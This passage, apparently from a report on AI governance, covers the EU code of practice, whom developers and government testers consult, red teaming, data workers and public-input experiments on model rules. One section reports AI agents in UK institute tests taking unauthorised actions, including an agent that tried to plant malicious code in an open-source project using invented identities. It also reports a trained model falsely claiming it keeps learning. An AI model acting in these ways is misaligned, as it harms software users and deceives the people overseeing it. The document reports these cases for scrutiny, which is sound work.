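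The final code does not require companies to consult the "affected persons" mentioned in Article 56. When gathering background information on a risk, signatories may use "methods such as" web searches, literature reviews, expert interviews, and surveys or community consultations that include vulnerable groups. Consultation is the last of eight examples. Dialogue with affected people after a model's release is also one example among several. The code sets more definite qualifications for people who test models, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work, which someone turned down for a flat by a screening tool would not usually have.

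### Why discrimination left the mandatory list

Lobbying is the most obvious explanation. Two of the most powerful companies in the process asked for a particular change, and it appeared in the next draft. It was also part of a wider retreat. The second draft had committed signatories to "copyright due diligence" on data they acquired from others, for instance, and the third asked only for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. The Commission was trying to cut regulation at the time, and the American vice president, J. D. Vance, had attacked European AI rules at the Paris summit in February. (The US government's letter against the code came later, in April, so it cannot have influenced the third draft.)

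However, the companies' identical wording is better evidence that they coordinated, or copied from the same trade association, than that the chairs did as they asked. The campaigners' account is also the only source for that wording. The papers went to national governments, whose representatives met the chairs, so the request may not have reached the chairs through the provider workshops. Access to the workshops also didn't guarantee success. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was on the workshop list and wanted the code to deal with more immediate concerns. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, it objected to the selected systemic risks and noted that it had already done so after the first draft. All four risks in the final code had been in every draft in some form.

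A more defensible reason is that loss of control fits the legal definition's words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" more easily than discrimination does, since small, old models can discriminate but only a very capable one could escape human control. The AI Office had already raised concerns about the definition in a note in the second draft. It said that all providers, including those that did not sign the code, had to interpret "systemic risk" in the same way, and that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead.

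CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls this reading narrow because it requires advanced capabilities to cause the risk, and notes that Recital 110, an introductory passage of the Act, explicitly gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. The objection is strong, since the people who wrote the definition evidently did not think it excluded discrimination. The law also did not change between December and March, so the definition can explain the timing only if there was new pressure to read it narrowly. Google and Microsoft applied such pressure by arguing that the code went "beyond the scope of the AI Act". Lobbying and the legal definition are compatible explanations, since a plausible legal argument makes a lobbyist more likely to succeed.

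Another argument for the narrow reading is that other laws already cover discrimination. The AI Act has separate rules on bias for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and European equality law applies whether or not anyone uses AI. No similar body of law covers losing control of a model. The civil society groups replied that relying on these other laws shifts responsibility to companies that build products on a model, and that these companies may not be able to see or correct flaws inside it.

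The chairs' expertise cannot explain why discrimination was removed from the list, because the same people had put it there. It may help explain why loss of control stayed. Several of the nine who led the systemic risk groups, including Bengio and Marta Ziosi, have worked on risks from the most advanced models. When choosing systemic risks for the second draft, the chairs considered whether major international documents recognised a risk, and they named the interim version of Bengio's Safety Report, a report that began at Bletchley Park, as one of those documents. They also considered whether harm could spread quickly and whether anyone could reverse it, and these considerations also fit loss of control better than discrimination. But the chairs had used all of these considerations in December and still included discrimination.

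The most likely explanation is that company pressure prompted the change and the ambiguous definition made it defensible, while the chairs' background helped loss of control keep its place in the code as a risk. The minutes of the provider workshops and the AI Office's legal advice might confirm or refute this.

Better access might not have helped rights groups keep discrimination as a mandatory risk, because they mainly lacked bargaining power. The chairs had the argument for it in writing from the first draft onwards, so a lack of information does not explain why they dropped it.

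### Staying or walking out

Large providers had more bargaining power than the other participants because they could threaten not to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative told the campaigners that a code no large provider signed would have been "a joke, a massive waste of resources". But if all 350 other organisations had walked out, the Commission could still have published the code, because Article 56 says only that they "may support" the drafting.

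Reporters Without Borders, which had warned about deepfakes, propaganda and inaccurate information from language models, walked out of the drafting process. Another representative said anonymously that most groups that considered leaving faced a dilemma. If they stayed, the Commission could claim they approved of a text they disliked, but if they left, the minimum standards might fall further. Many groups also had only one or two people following the entire process, while a source at a non-profit said that the big technology companies' policy teams outnumbered those of all the civil society groups combined.

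Neither choice had much visible effect. The groups that stayed may have won the slightly firmer wording on discrimination in the final code, but they did not get discrimination restored to the list of risks that every signatory must assess. By the end of July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, but Meta had refused despite the concessions to industry.

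### The Ombudsman complaint and the changes of 2026

In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl filed a separate complaint with Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It concerned three organisations the Commission had hired to support the drafting: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services. The campaigners also reported in their investigation that Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of CEPS.

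Insiders said that the consultants, who did not write the code, prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. This work is still sensitive when hundreds of submissions arrive and the chairs have a few weeks to produce a new draft, because a point left out of a summary may never reach them. Nobody has shown that this happened. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, but could be a problem "from a political, democratic or representative point of view". The two groups went to Anjinho after the Commission did not answer their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

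Anjinho does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint about the consultants. The complaint was not among the three open inquiries about AI that she described in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

One of the three inquiries concerns the code, but it began with a different complaint. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* dates the inquiry's opening to 19 February 2026. A member of the European Parliament had noticed that the Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models use, while the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission answered that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission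 for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, Anjinho asked the Commission to explain that position. If the Commission is correct, a group that lost an argument during the drafting cannot ask it to correct that one point afterwards.

Anjinho also asked how the Commission would decide whether to give the code "general validity", a power in Article 56 that could have extended it across the EU. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a package meant to simplify the AI Act, removed that power and required the Commission only to monitor codes, assess them and publish its assessment. The Commission can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate. Otherwise, the code will apply only to companies that choose to sign it. The regulation did not change the code's list of risks. The AI Office can encourage a review of the code, which would give rights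 groups another chance to argue for adding discrimination to that list, but Article 56 still does not guarantee them a place in the drafting.

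## Whom companies and government testers consult before a model is released

Even under the EU code, companies mostly decide for themselves whom to consult when they assess a model. Their choice matters most before release, while they can still change the safeguards or cancel the launch. After release, people affected by the model can usually do little more than complain.

### Consultation in ordinary AI companies

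In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared the intended benefits of involving stakeholders, as described in official guidance, with what developers do. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in a system, from its engineers to the people it affects. The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and rights groups, but excluded guidance written by companies. They identified five main intended benefits in the documents.

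| Expected benefit | Organisations that mention it (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Sharing decision-making power more widely | 26 |
| Understanding the setting in which people will use the system | 26 |
| Anticipating risks | 22 |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 |
| Outside scrutiny and monitoring | 15 |

Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 people who work on AI products and interviewed ten of them. Most questions were about one system the respondent had worked on, so the answers reflect experience more than good intentions. The most common reasons for involving stakeholders were commercial. Of the respondents, 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48% wanted to make the system easier to use, while only 11% wanted to give people affected by the system a say. One interviewee said that managers cared only about whether customers would buy the product.

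Developers mostly involved the people who mattered to sales. Typical users took part in 58% of cases and domain experts in 23%. Only 4% of respondents had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Similarly, 11% had involved affected people who did not use the system, although 32% said there were such people. Developers therefore consulted the public in at most about one in seven of the cases where they thought their system affected it, and affected non-users in at most about one in three.

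Kallina and colleagues also found no significant evidence that developers consulted a group more often when they expected to affect it. Their test could hardly have detected such a pattern for the public, since 4% of 130 is about five people.

Consultation also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which took place after developers had settled what the system was for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users or the people it would affect. Managers, or a client's managers, usually decided it. For example, developers of a tenant-screening tool might ask letting agents whether its menus are confusing, but not ask tenants whether agents should use such a tool.

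Developers who find a problem may struggle to get anyone to act on it. Eight of the ten interviewees said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but found that management would respond only to bad press that threatened the company's numbers.

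The survey's respondents were mostly men in the UK, and 99 of them came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers had to rely on screening questions. They also advertised the survey as about stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who already cared about it, so the true figures may be lower. Groves and colleagues, whose earlier study Kallina and colleagues summarise, deliberately interviewed practitioners who favoured public participation. Those practitioners knew the recommended methods but rarely saw them used, which they blamed on a lack of time and money.

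### Outside experts at the leading companies

The developers of the most capable models cannot list everyone a general-purpose model will affect. Before a release, they consult outsiders mostly for what Kallina and colleagues call "expert involvement", meaning advice from specialists who do not represent affected communities.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the tests it ran before launching Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 names the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester of cyber abilities. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the table relies on Stelling and colleagues' analysis of company frameworks.

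| Outside party | What the company asks of it | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|
| METR, a group that tests AI models (Anthropic) | Test how far a model could automate AI research | None described; outside testers' input informs the launch decision |
| UK AI Security Institute (Anthropic) | Test a model's hacking skills in a simulated environment | None described |
| Reviewer of risk reports (Anthropic) | Publish comments on the company's reasoning and redactions | None described; executives have already approved the report |
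| Yearly compliance reviewer (Anthropic) | Check that the company followed its own procedures | None described |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board (Anthropic) | Receive risk reports, approve the choice of reviewers, request reviews | Can withhold approval when the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' risks |
| Security auditors and safeguard testers (OpenAI) | Audit security for highly capable models and try to break safeguards | None described; leadership decides and the board can reverse it |
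| Outside experts (Google DeepMind) | Give optional advice on safeguards | None |
| Government authorities (Google DeepMind) | Receive information if a model reaches a critical level and threatens public safety | None described |

Anthropic's review of risk reports is the most ambitious arrangement in the table, but it comes late in the process. Staff draft a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve it and send it to the board and the trust. The reviewer receives the report within a week after that and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees a report, but has not promised this. It publishes these reports every three to six months, so a new model can come out between them, although a much more capable one requires a separate analysis.

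Anthropic must commission a full review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review when neither condition applies.

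The company judges whether a model has crossed that threshold, and outsiders may disagree. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* to Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Although 1.9 is close to double, Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the rate of progress, so METR's estimate and the threshold may not measure the same thing. An outside reviewer could help settle such a dispute, but part of the dispute is whether the company has to appoint one.

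Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism of it as long as they keep confidential details private. That permission matters because Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies they studied 0% on promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings. They scored an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, so the company might do better on that point now.

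| What Stelling and colleagues scored | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| External audit and review | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Not interfering with outside findings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk committee on the board | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| Risk governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% |

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. Some of the high scores mean less than they seem to. OpenAI's 90% is for a committee of its own directors. Anthropic's 75% for external audit is for a review of whether the company followed its procedures, and it could follow them perfectly and still accept too much risk.

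Outside help is also concentrated on certain harms. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the sections on external testing cover automated research, cyber safeguards and attacks that hijack an AI agent with hidden instructions. The chapter on bias, child safety and mental health has no section on external testing, and Anthropic says it ran most of that chapter's tests in-house. The card also has 27 pages on the model's welfare, including interviews with the model about its circumstances. It has no comparable chapter of interviews with people the model might affect, though Anthropic has asked the public about rules for its models in a separate project. Interviewing a model is much cheaper than finding a fair sample of tenants or welfare claimants, which may explain part of the difference.

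Outsiders whom a company does not consult can still examine some of what it publishes about a model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google to see how transparent and verifiable they were. But reviewers who have only the published documents cannot test the model or change it before launch.

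### Who does the red teaming

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it behave harmfully. Testers often use collections of hostile prompts, and the categories in a collection determine which harms they look for. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such collections. Fifteen were doctoral students, one was an undergraduate and one was in high school. They lived in eight countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from outside the field.

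Ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing collections, usually along with someone else's definition of harm. One of them ranked harms himself while choosing data. He took his prompts from a popular collection and kept mostly those about illegal activity, because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another interviewee's team built a collection about stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

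The interviewees knew they lacked some of the expertise they needed. One said that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional. Another, working abroad, was unsure whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law there differed from his home country's. A third found that a model gave a harsh warning when asked in English about phone use and eyesight, but a reassuring answer when asked in Chinese.

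Studying what users do can reveal harms that nobody has listed. One interviewee studied real conversations with a chatbot and then sorted them into six types of risk, while another set 22 categories before testing began. In the first approach, the researcher still decides how to classify each conversation. It also misses people who never talk to the chatbot, such as a tenant whose landlord uses it.

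Alvarado Garcia and colleagues mostly interviewed academics. Only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed, so the interviews are weak evidence about red teams inside the largest companies. Those companies recruit other specialists for some risks. Mowshowitz quotes results from a biology trial of Mythos 5.2 in which a team of experts on phages, viruses that infect bacteria, produced the best-rated report. Biologists are an obvious choice for a test about biological weapons, and a company that considered unfair evictions a comparable harm would have the same reason to recruit housing lawyers and tenants.

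### Data workers

People with even less influence than a doctoral student do much of the safety work. According to its system card, Anthropic uses data work platforms to find workers who choose between model outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It requires these platforms to pay fairly and follow its standards for workers' wellbeing. The card does not describe any role for workers in deciding what counts as harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research showing that data workers who prepare red teaming prompts must make judgement calls without clear guidance. These workers may therefore interpret a company's categories every day without being able to change them.

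The best-known example is from Nairobi. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*, an investigation for TIME, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that OpenAI could build a filter for its products. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and all four whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama disputed parts of this account, including the pay and the amount of text workers had to read. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on AI systems and social media voted in Nairobi to form a content moderators' union.

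The filter protected users from material that the workers had to read first. A test of the finished model cannot detect the harm to those workers, because it happened while people were making the model safer. To include it, an assessor would also have to look at how the company produced its data.

Workers could help write the rules for labelling content. Companies have a reason to keep control of the categories, since labels are of little use if each worker defines hate speech differently, but consistency requires only that everyone follow the same rules. Workers see thousands of borderline cases, and a moderator in Nairobi may recognise a threat in Swahili slang that an engineer in San Francisco would miss. A union could negotiate regular meetings at which workers propose changes to the categories. This would be closer to the partnership rung on Arnstein's ladder than a wellbeing standard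 is.

### Government testing in the UK

Government testers could correct some of the companies' blind spots, but they also study only some harms. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A small team of specialists has good reason to specialise, but ministers chose this focus, and as a result discrimination gets less attention from the British testers best placed to examine a model before launch.

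The institute has had unusually deep access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2025 account of giving government researchers models at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information. The researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences.

Government testers' access to a model before release depends on the company. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK's safety testing institute test it first, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then, but this does not explain the decision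 well, because the institute had been able to test Mythos 5 under similar restrictions.

A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of its 122 test runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the company's cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber tests. That might be why the institute did not get Mythos 5.1, but Ticong found no public explanation.

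The institute had access again for the next model. Mowshowitz discusses its tests in his commentary on the Mythos 5.2 system card, and the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes testing a pre-release version. The missed release still matters because a tester who can lose access has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. Nobody has shown that the institute softened a finding for this reason, and its report on Mythos 5 was critical.

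### Government testing in the US

The American government has more power over releases but has explained less about how it uses that power. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

The government also intervened outside that framework the same month. On 9 June Anthropic launched two models, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that Mythos 5 would first go to a small group of users "in collaboration with the US government". Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's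 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, the public cannot check which harms officials test for, whom they consult or what result would lead them to hold back a model. A rights group that wanted officials to test for discrimination would not know whether they already do. Companies also cannot easily prepare for a standard they have not seen.

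### Which parts of testing need secrecy

The security case for closed testing is strong. Details of a weapons test could help an attacker. Testers often work with versions of a model without safeguards, and the attempt to plant malicious code shows that such tests can endanger outsiders even when professionals run them. Companies are also more likely to share internal security information with a few people who can keep it private. If companies knew the exact test questions in advance, they could train a model to pass without making it safer.

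These arguments apply to prompts, methods, access to unreleased models and some results, but they are much weaker for the choice of which harms to test. If a government announced that it would test whether models treat rental applicants differently because of their names, the announcement would not help anyone build a weapon. Testers could keep the names and application forms secret so that companies could not train for them, and a tenants' group could still argue beforehand that the test should also cover disability. A published list of harms might show attackers which dangers nobody is checking, so officials could leave a few sensitive items off it. But companies already publish the main categories, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, in their policies.

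Governments and companies could also publish how much risk they accept, who tests a model, and whether those testers can delay a release. Testers can publish some results after a model is released. In December 2026 the UK institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which gives the success rates of two OpenAI models against a simulated company network and the median cost of an attack by one of them ($168). The reasons for secrecy also need separate scrutiny. Anthropic's policy lets the company redact a public risk report for legal, safety and privacy reasons and to protect trade secrets, and only some of these redactions make anyone safer.

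Thirty days is too short to consult affected groups about a model and design a good test for their concerns. But a government could consult them once a year on the list of harms, since the list can stay much the same from one model to the next. It could publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting their suggestions, and have the tests ready before a company hands over its next model.

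## Experiments that let the public set rules for AI models

Since 2023, several AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. The questions are mostly about a model's tone, honesty and refusals, not about weapons or loss of control. They are still relevant to risk assessment because, for example, a rule against discrimination implies that discrimination is a harm worth testing for. The best-documented experiment is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. The two organisations published the votes, the resulting rules and the test results, so anyone can trace the public's suggestions through to a trained model.

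### From public suggestions to 75 principles

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution. A model then compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and developers use those choices in training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate such a list more easily than the unexplained choices of paid raters. But Anthropic's own staff had put together the list behind Claude. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they made an alternative:

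1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region. Its tools did not cover race.
2. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The published average of 34 is actually the number of votes per statement.)
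3. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, nonsensical or impossible to put into practice through training, which left 275.
4. The researchers ranked these by a score that favours agreement between groups, and took the highest until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's list.
5. They merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list has 75 principles, compared with Anthropic's 58.

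The sample did not represent the whole public, because people could take part only if they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers added this condition because participants in earlier trials had been confused and submitted irrelevant statements. But in March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. People who had never heard of chatbots could not vote, even if screening software had turned them down for a flat.

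Moderation also involved choices. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, its public account of the project, Anthropic lists the judgement calls it made and accepts that reasonable people may disagree with them. For example, the moderators removed a statement that would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. It concerned who gets access, while the experiment covered only how a model responds.

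### The score that favours agreement between groups

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote. In this experiment it found two, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers cleaned the data. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the formula for scoring a statement. For each group, the platform estimates the chance that a member agrees:

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

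It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when a statement has no votes, and their effect shrinks as votes come in. Suppose group A casts 100 votes on each of two statements and group B casts 20 on each.

| Statement | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Total agree votes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 of 100 | 15 of 20 | 95 | 81/102 × 16/22 = 0.58 |
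| Y | 100 of 100 | 4 of 20 | 104 | 101/102 × 5/22 = 0.23 |

Statement Y has more votes but a much lower score, because most of group B rejects it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the collective constitution amounts to a kind of majority rule. Part of this objection does not hold, because the formula prevents a large group from outvoting a small one.

Neither statement would have made the final list, where the lowest score was 0.723. A statement needed about 85% support in each group if support was equal, or about 72% in one group if the other was unanimous. Either group could therefore block a statement, which removed most of what people disagreed about. A statement that put the common good before individual rights failed, as did one that put individual liberty before collective welfare. The researchers' starting examples included prioritising the needs of marginalised communities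 and correcting historical injustices, but neither is among the 75 principles. Huang and colleagues do not explain why, but low support in one group would have been enough to exclude them.

The formula protects groups that vote alike, which may have little to do with who bears a harm. Imagine that 30 of 1,000 participants use wheelchairs, 20 of them in an opinion group of 700 and 10 in a group of 300. All 30 vote against a statement that everyone else supports. The score is

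(681 / 702) × (291 / 302) = 0.93,

so the statement passes easily. In the real experiment, the surviving statements received at most about 140 votes each on average, so only about four of the 30 would even have seen it.

### What the public's list included

Huang and colleagues found that about half the concepts in the public's list and Anthropic's list overlap. The public's list puts more weight on impartiality, clear answers and access for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's list concentrates on preventing bad behaviour.

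The public's list also left some people out. It has no principles about not offending people from non-Western cultures or poorer countries, while Anthropic's has four. This is not very surprising, since every participant lived in the United States, although one of the starting examples they were given was about respecting non-Western perspectives. The participants also showed less interest in the safety community's concerns. The last 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles deal mostly with threats to humanity and with an AI system's desire for power, self-preservation or an identity of its own. The public's list has only a few like these, including one against controlling or ruling humans and one against eradicating them.

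### What changed in the model

The researchers trained one small model on each list and kept everything else the same, down to the random seeds.

| Test | Public's list | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language questions, correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
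| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The ratings use the Elo scale, also used in chess, and come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better response. The model based on the company's list had a small lead of 22 points, which means winning about 53 comparisons in 100. Huang and colleagues report that this gap only just reached statistical significance, but their abstract calls the two models equivalent, and Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

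The model trained on the public's list showed less bias, a difference Anthropic calls "clear but small". The test uses questions that a model cannot answer from the information given, to measure how often it falls back on a stereotype. A list that stresses objectivity might well make this less likely. But with only one model for each list, some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

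None of these tests shows whether the model follows the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model follows any particular principle in its constitution. When the researchers asked the public's model whether it could learn new things, it answered that it was continuously learning and getting smarter with more data, which suits a principle about learning from mistakes but breaks several about telling the truth. The researchers had also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic now thinks was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles had nothing to do with those prompts.

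The experiment had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. In 2026 it replaced its old list of principles with a longer document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Anthropic treats this new constitution as "the final authority" on how Claude should behave, and wrote it without a comparable public vote.

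### OpenAI's grants and its survey on the Model Spec

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". The winners included a team from Rappler, the Philippine news site co-founded by Maria Ressa. The teams tested ways of collecting opinions, but OpenAI did not have to act on the results. The company then set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its products, according to OODA Loop.

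A June 2023 pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project came closest to risk assessment. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes how members of the American public ranked the AI risks that most concerned them. The ranking was supposed to inform model tests and release conditions. If OpenAI had followed through, the public would have helped decide what to test for, which testers usually decide themselves.

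OpenAI's largest published exercise, reported in *Collective alignment* (2025), compared public opinion with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible responses to each, and gave reasons.

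To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a model rank the same responses according to it. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If that figure compares responses two at a time, guessing would give 50%, so the agreement is substantial but weaker than 80% may suggest. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had been trained on human preference data, which may have brought its reading of the Spec closer to the participants' views. The participants and the model disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

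OpenAI's researchers and a model then turned the disagreements into proposals, and internal reviewers decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the outcome:

| What participants wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Adopted |
| More political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
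| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed for more research and product work |

OpenAI did not check with the participants that the accepted wording reflected what they meant. It says public input is less likely to change the more authoritative rules in the Spec.

What happened later to the erotica proposal shows that the survey settled little. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended plans to allow adult content, arguing that people should have a lot of freedom in how they use AI. By March 2026 the company had dropped the plans. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), one outside analyst points to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health, and another calls the reversal "simply a pure business decision". Neither analyst mentions the survey. OpenAI had a reasonable ground for caution, because participants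 had judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot, but OpenAI itself had designed the survey that left those questions out.

OpenAI still presents public input as part of how it develops the Spec. In a later account of its approach, it says it is investing in collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI.

### Focus groups with marginalised communities

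In *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately recruited people who are more likely to be harmed. The 44 Americans joined eight online focus groups, two each for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants, and were paid $150 each for about two hours. Before the sessions, experts on abusive speech suggested themes, and the researchers used a model to generate conversations between a user and a chatbot. They picked ambiguous examples to give participants something to discuss.

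The researchers turned participants' comments into 38 rules and compared them with published rules for three models, including Claude. Some rules fit more than one category, so the shares below are percentages of all the labels the researchers assigned.

| Type of rule | Focus groups | Claude | Sparrow (DeepMind) | Llama 2 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
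| Impartiality | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humility | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |

The participants wanted impartial answers, as did Anthropic's much larger sample. Two very different methods led to the same complaint, which is better evidence of a gap in the companies' early rules than either result would be alone.

In the discussions, participants also gave reasons that a vote would not have captured, and pointed out harms that a test for insults would miss. In one example, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that he was no longer "underprivileged" enough for a scholarship. A participant worried that such a hasty answer could put someone off higher education altogether. In another, a chatbot blamed the small number of African Americans in technology on unequal access to computers. A participant thought this was only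 partly right because it ignored the poorer services that state governments provide to Black schools.

DeepMind's participants had less control over the subject than over the rules. As *CALMA* (2025) notes, Bergman and colleagues at DeepMind supplied the conversations and themes, whereas Anthropic's participants could suggest any statement. Bergman and colleagues asked the first group from each community what was missing and used the answers to prepare the second session. They did not train a model on the rules, and their study reports no change to a Google product.

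### Meta's forums and the Global Dialogues

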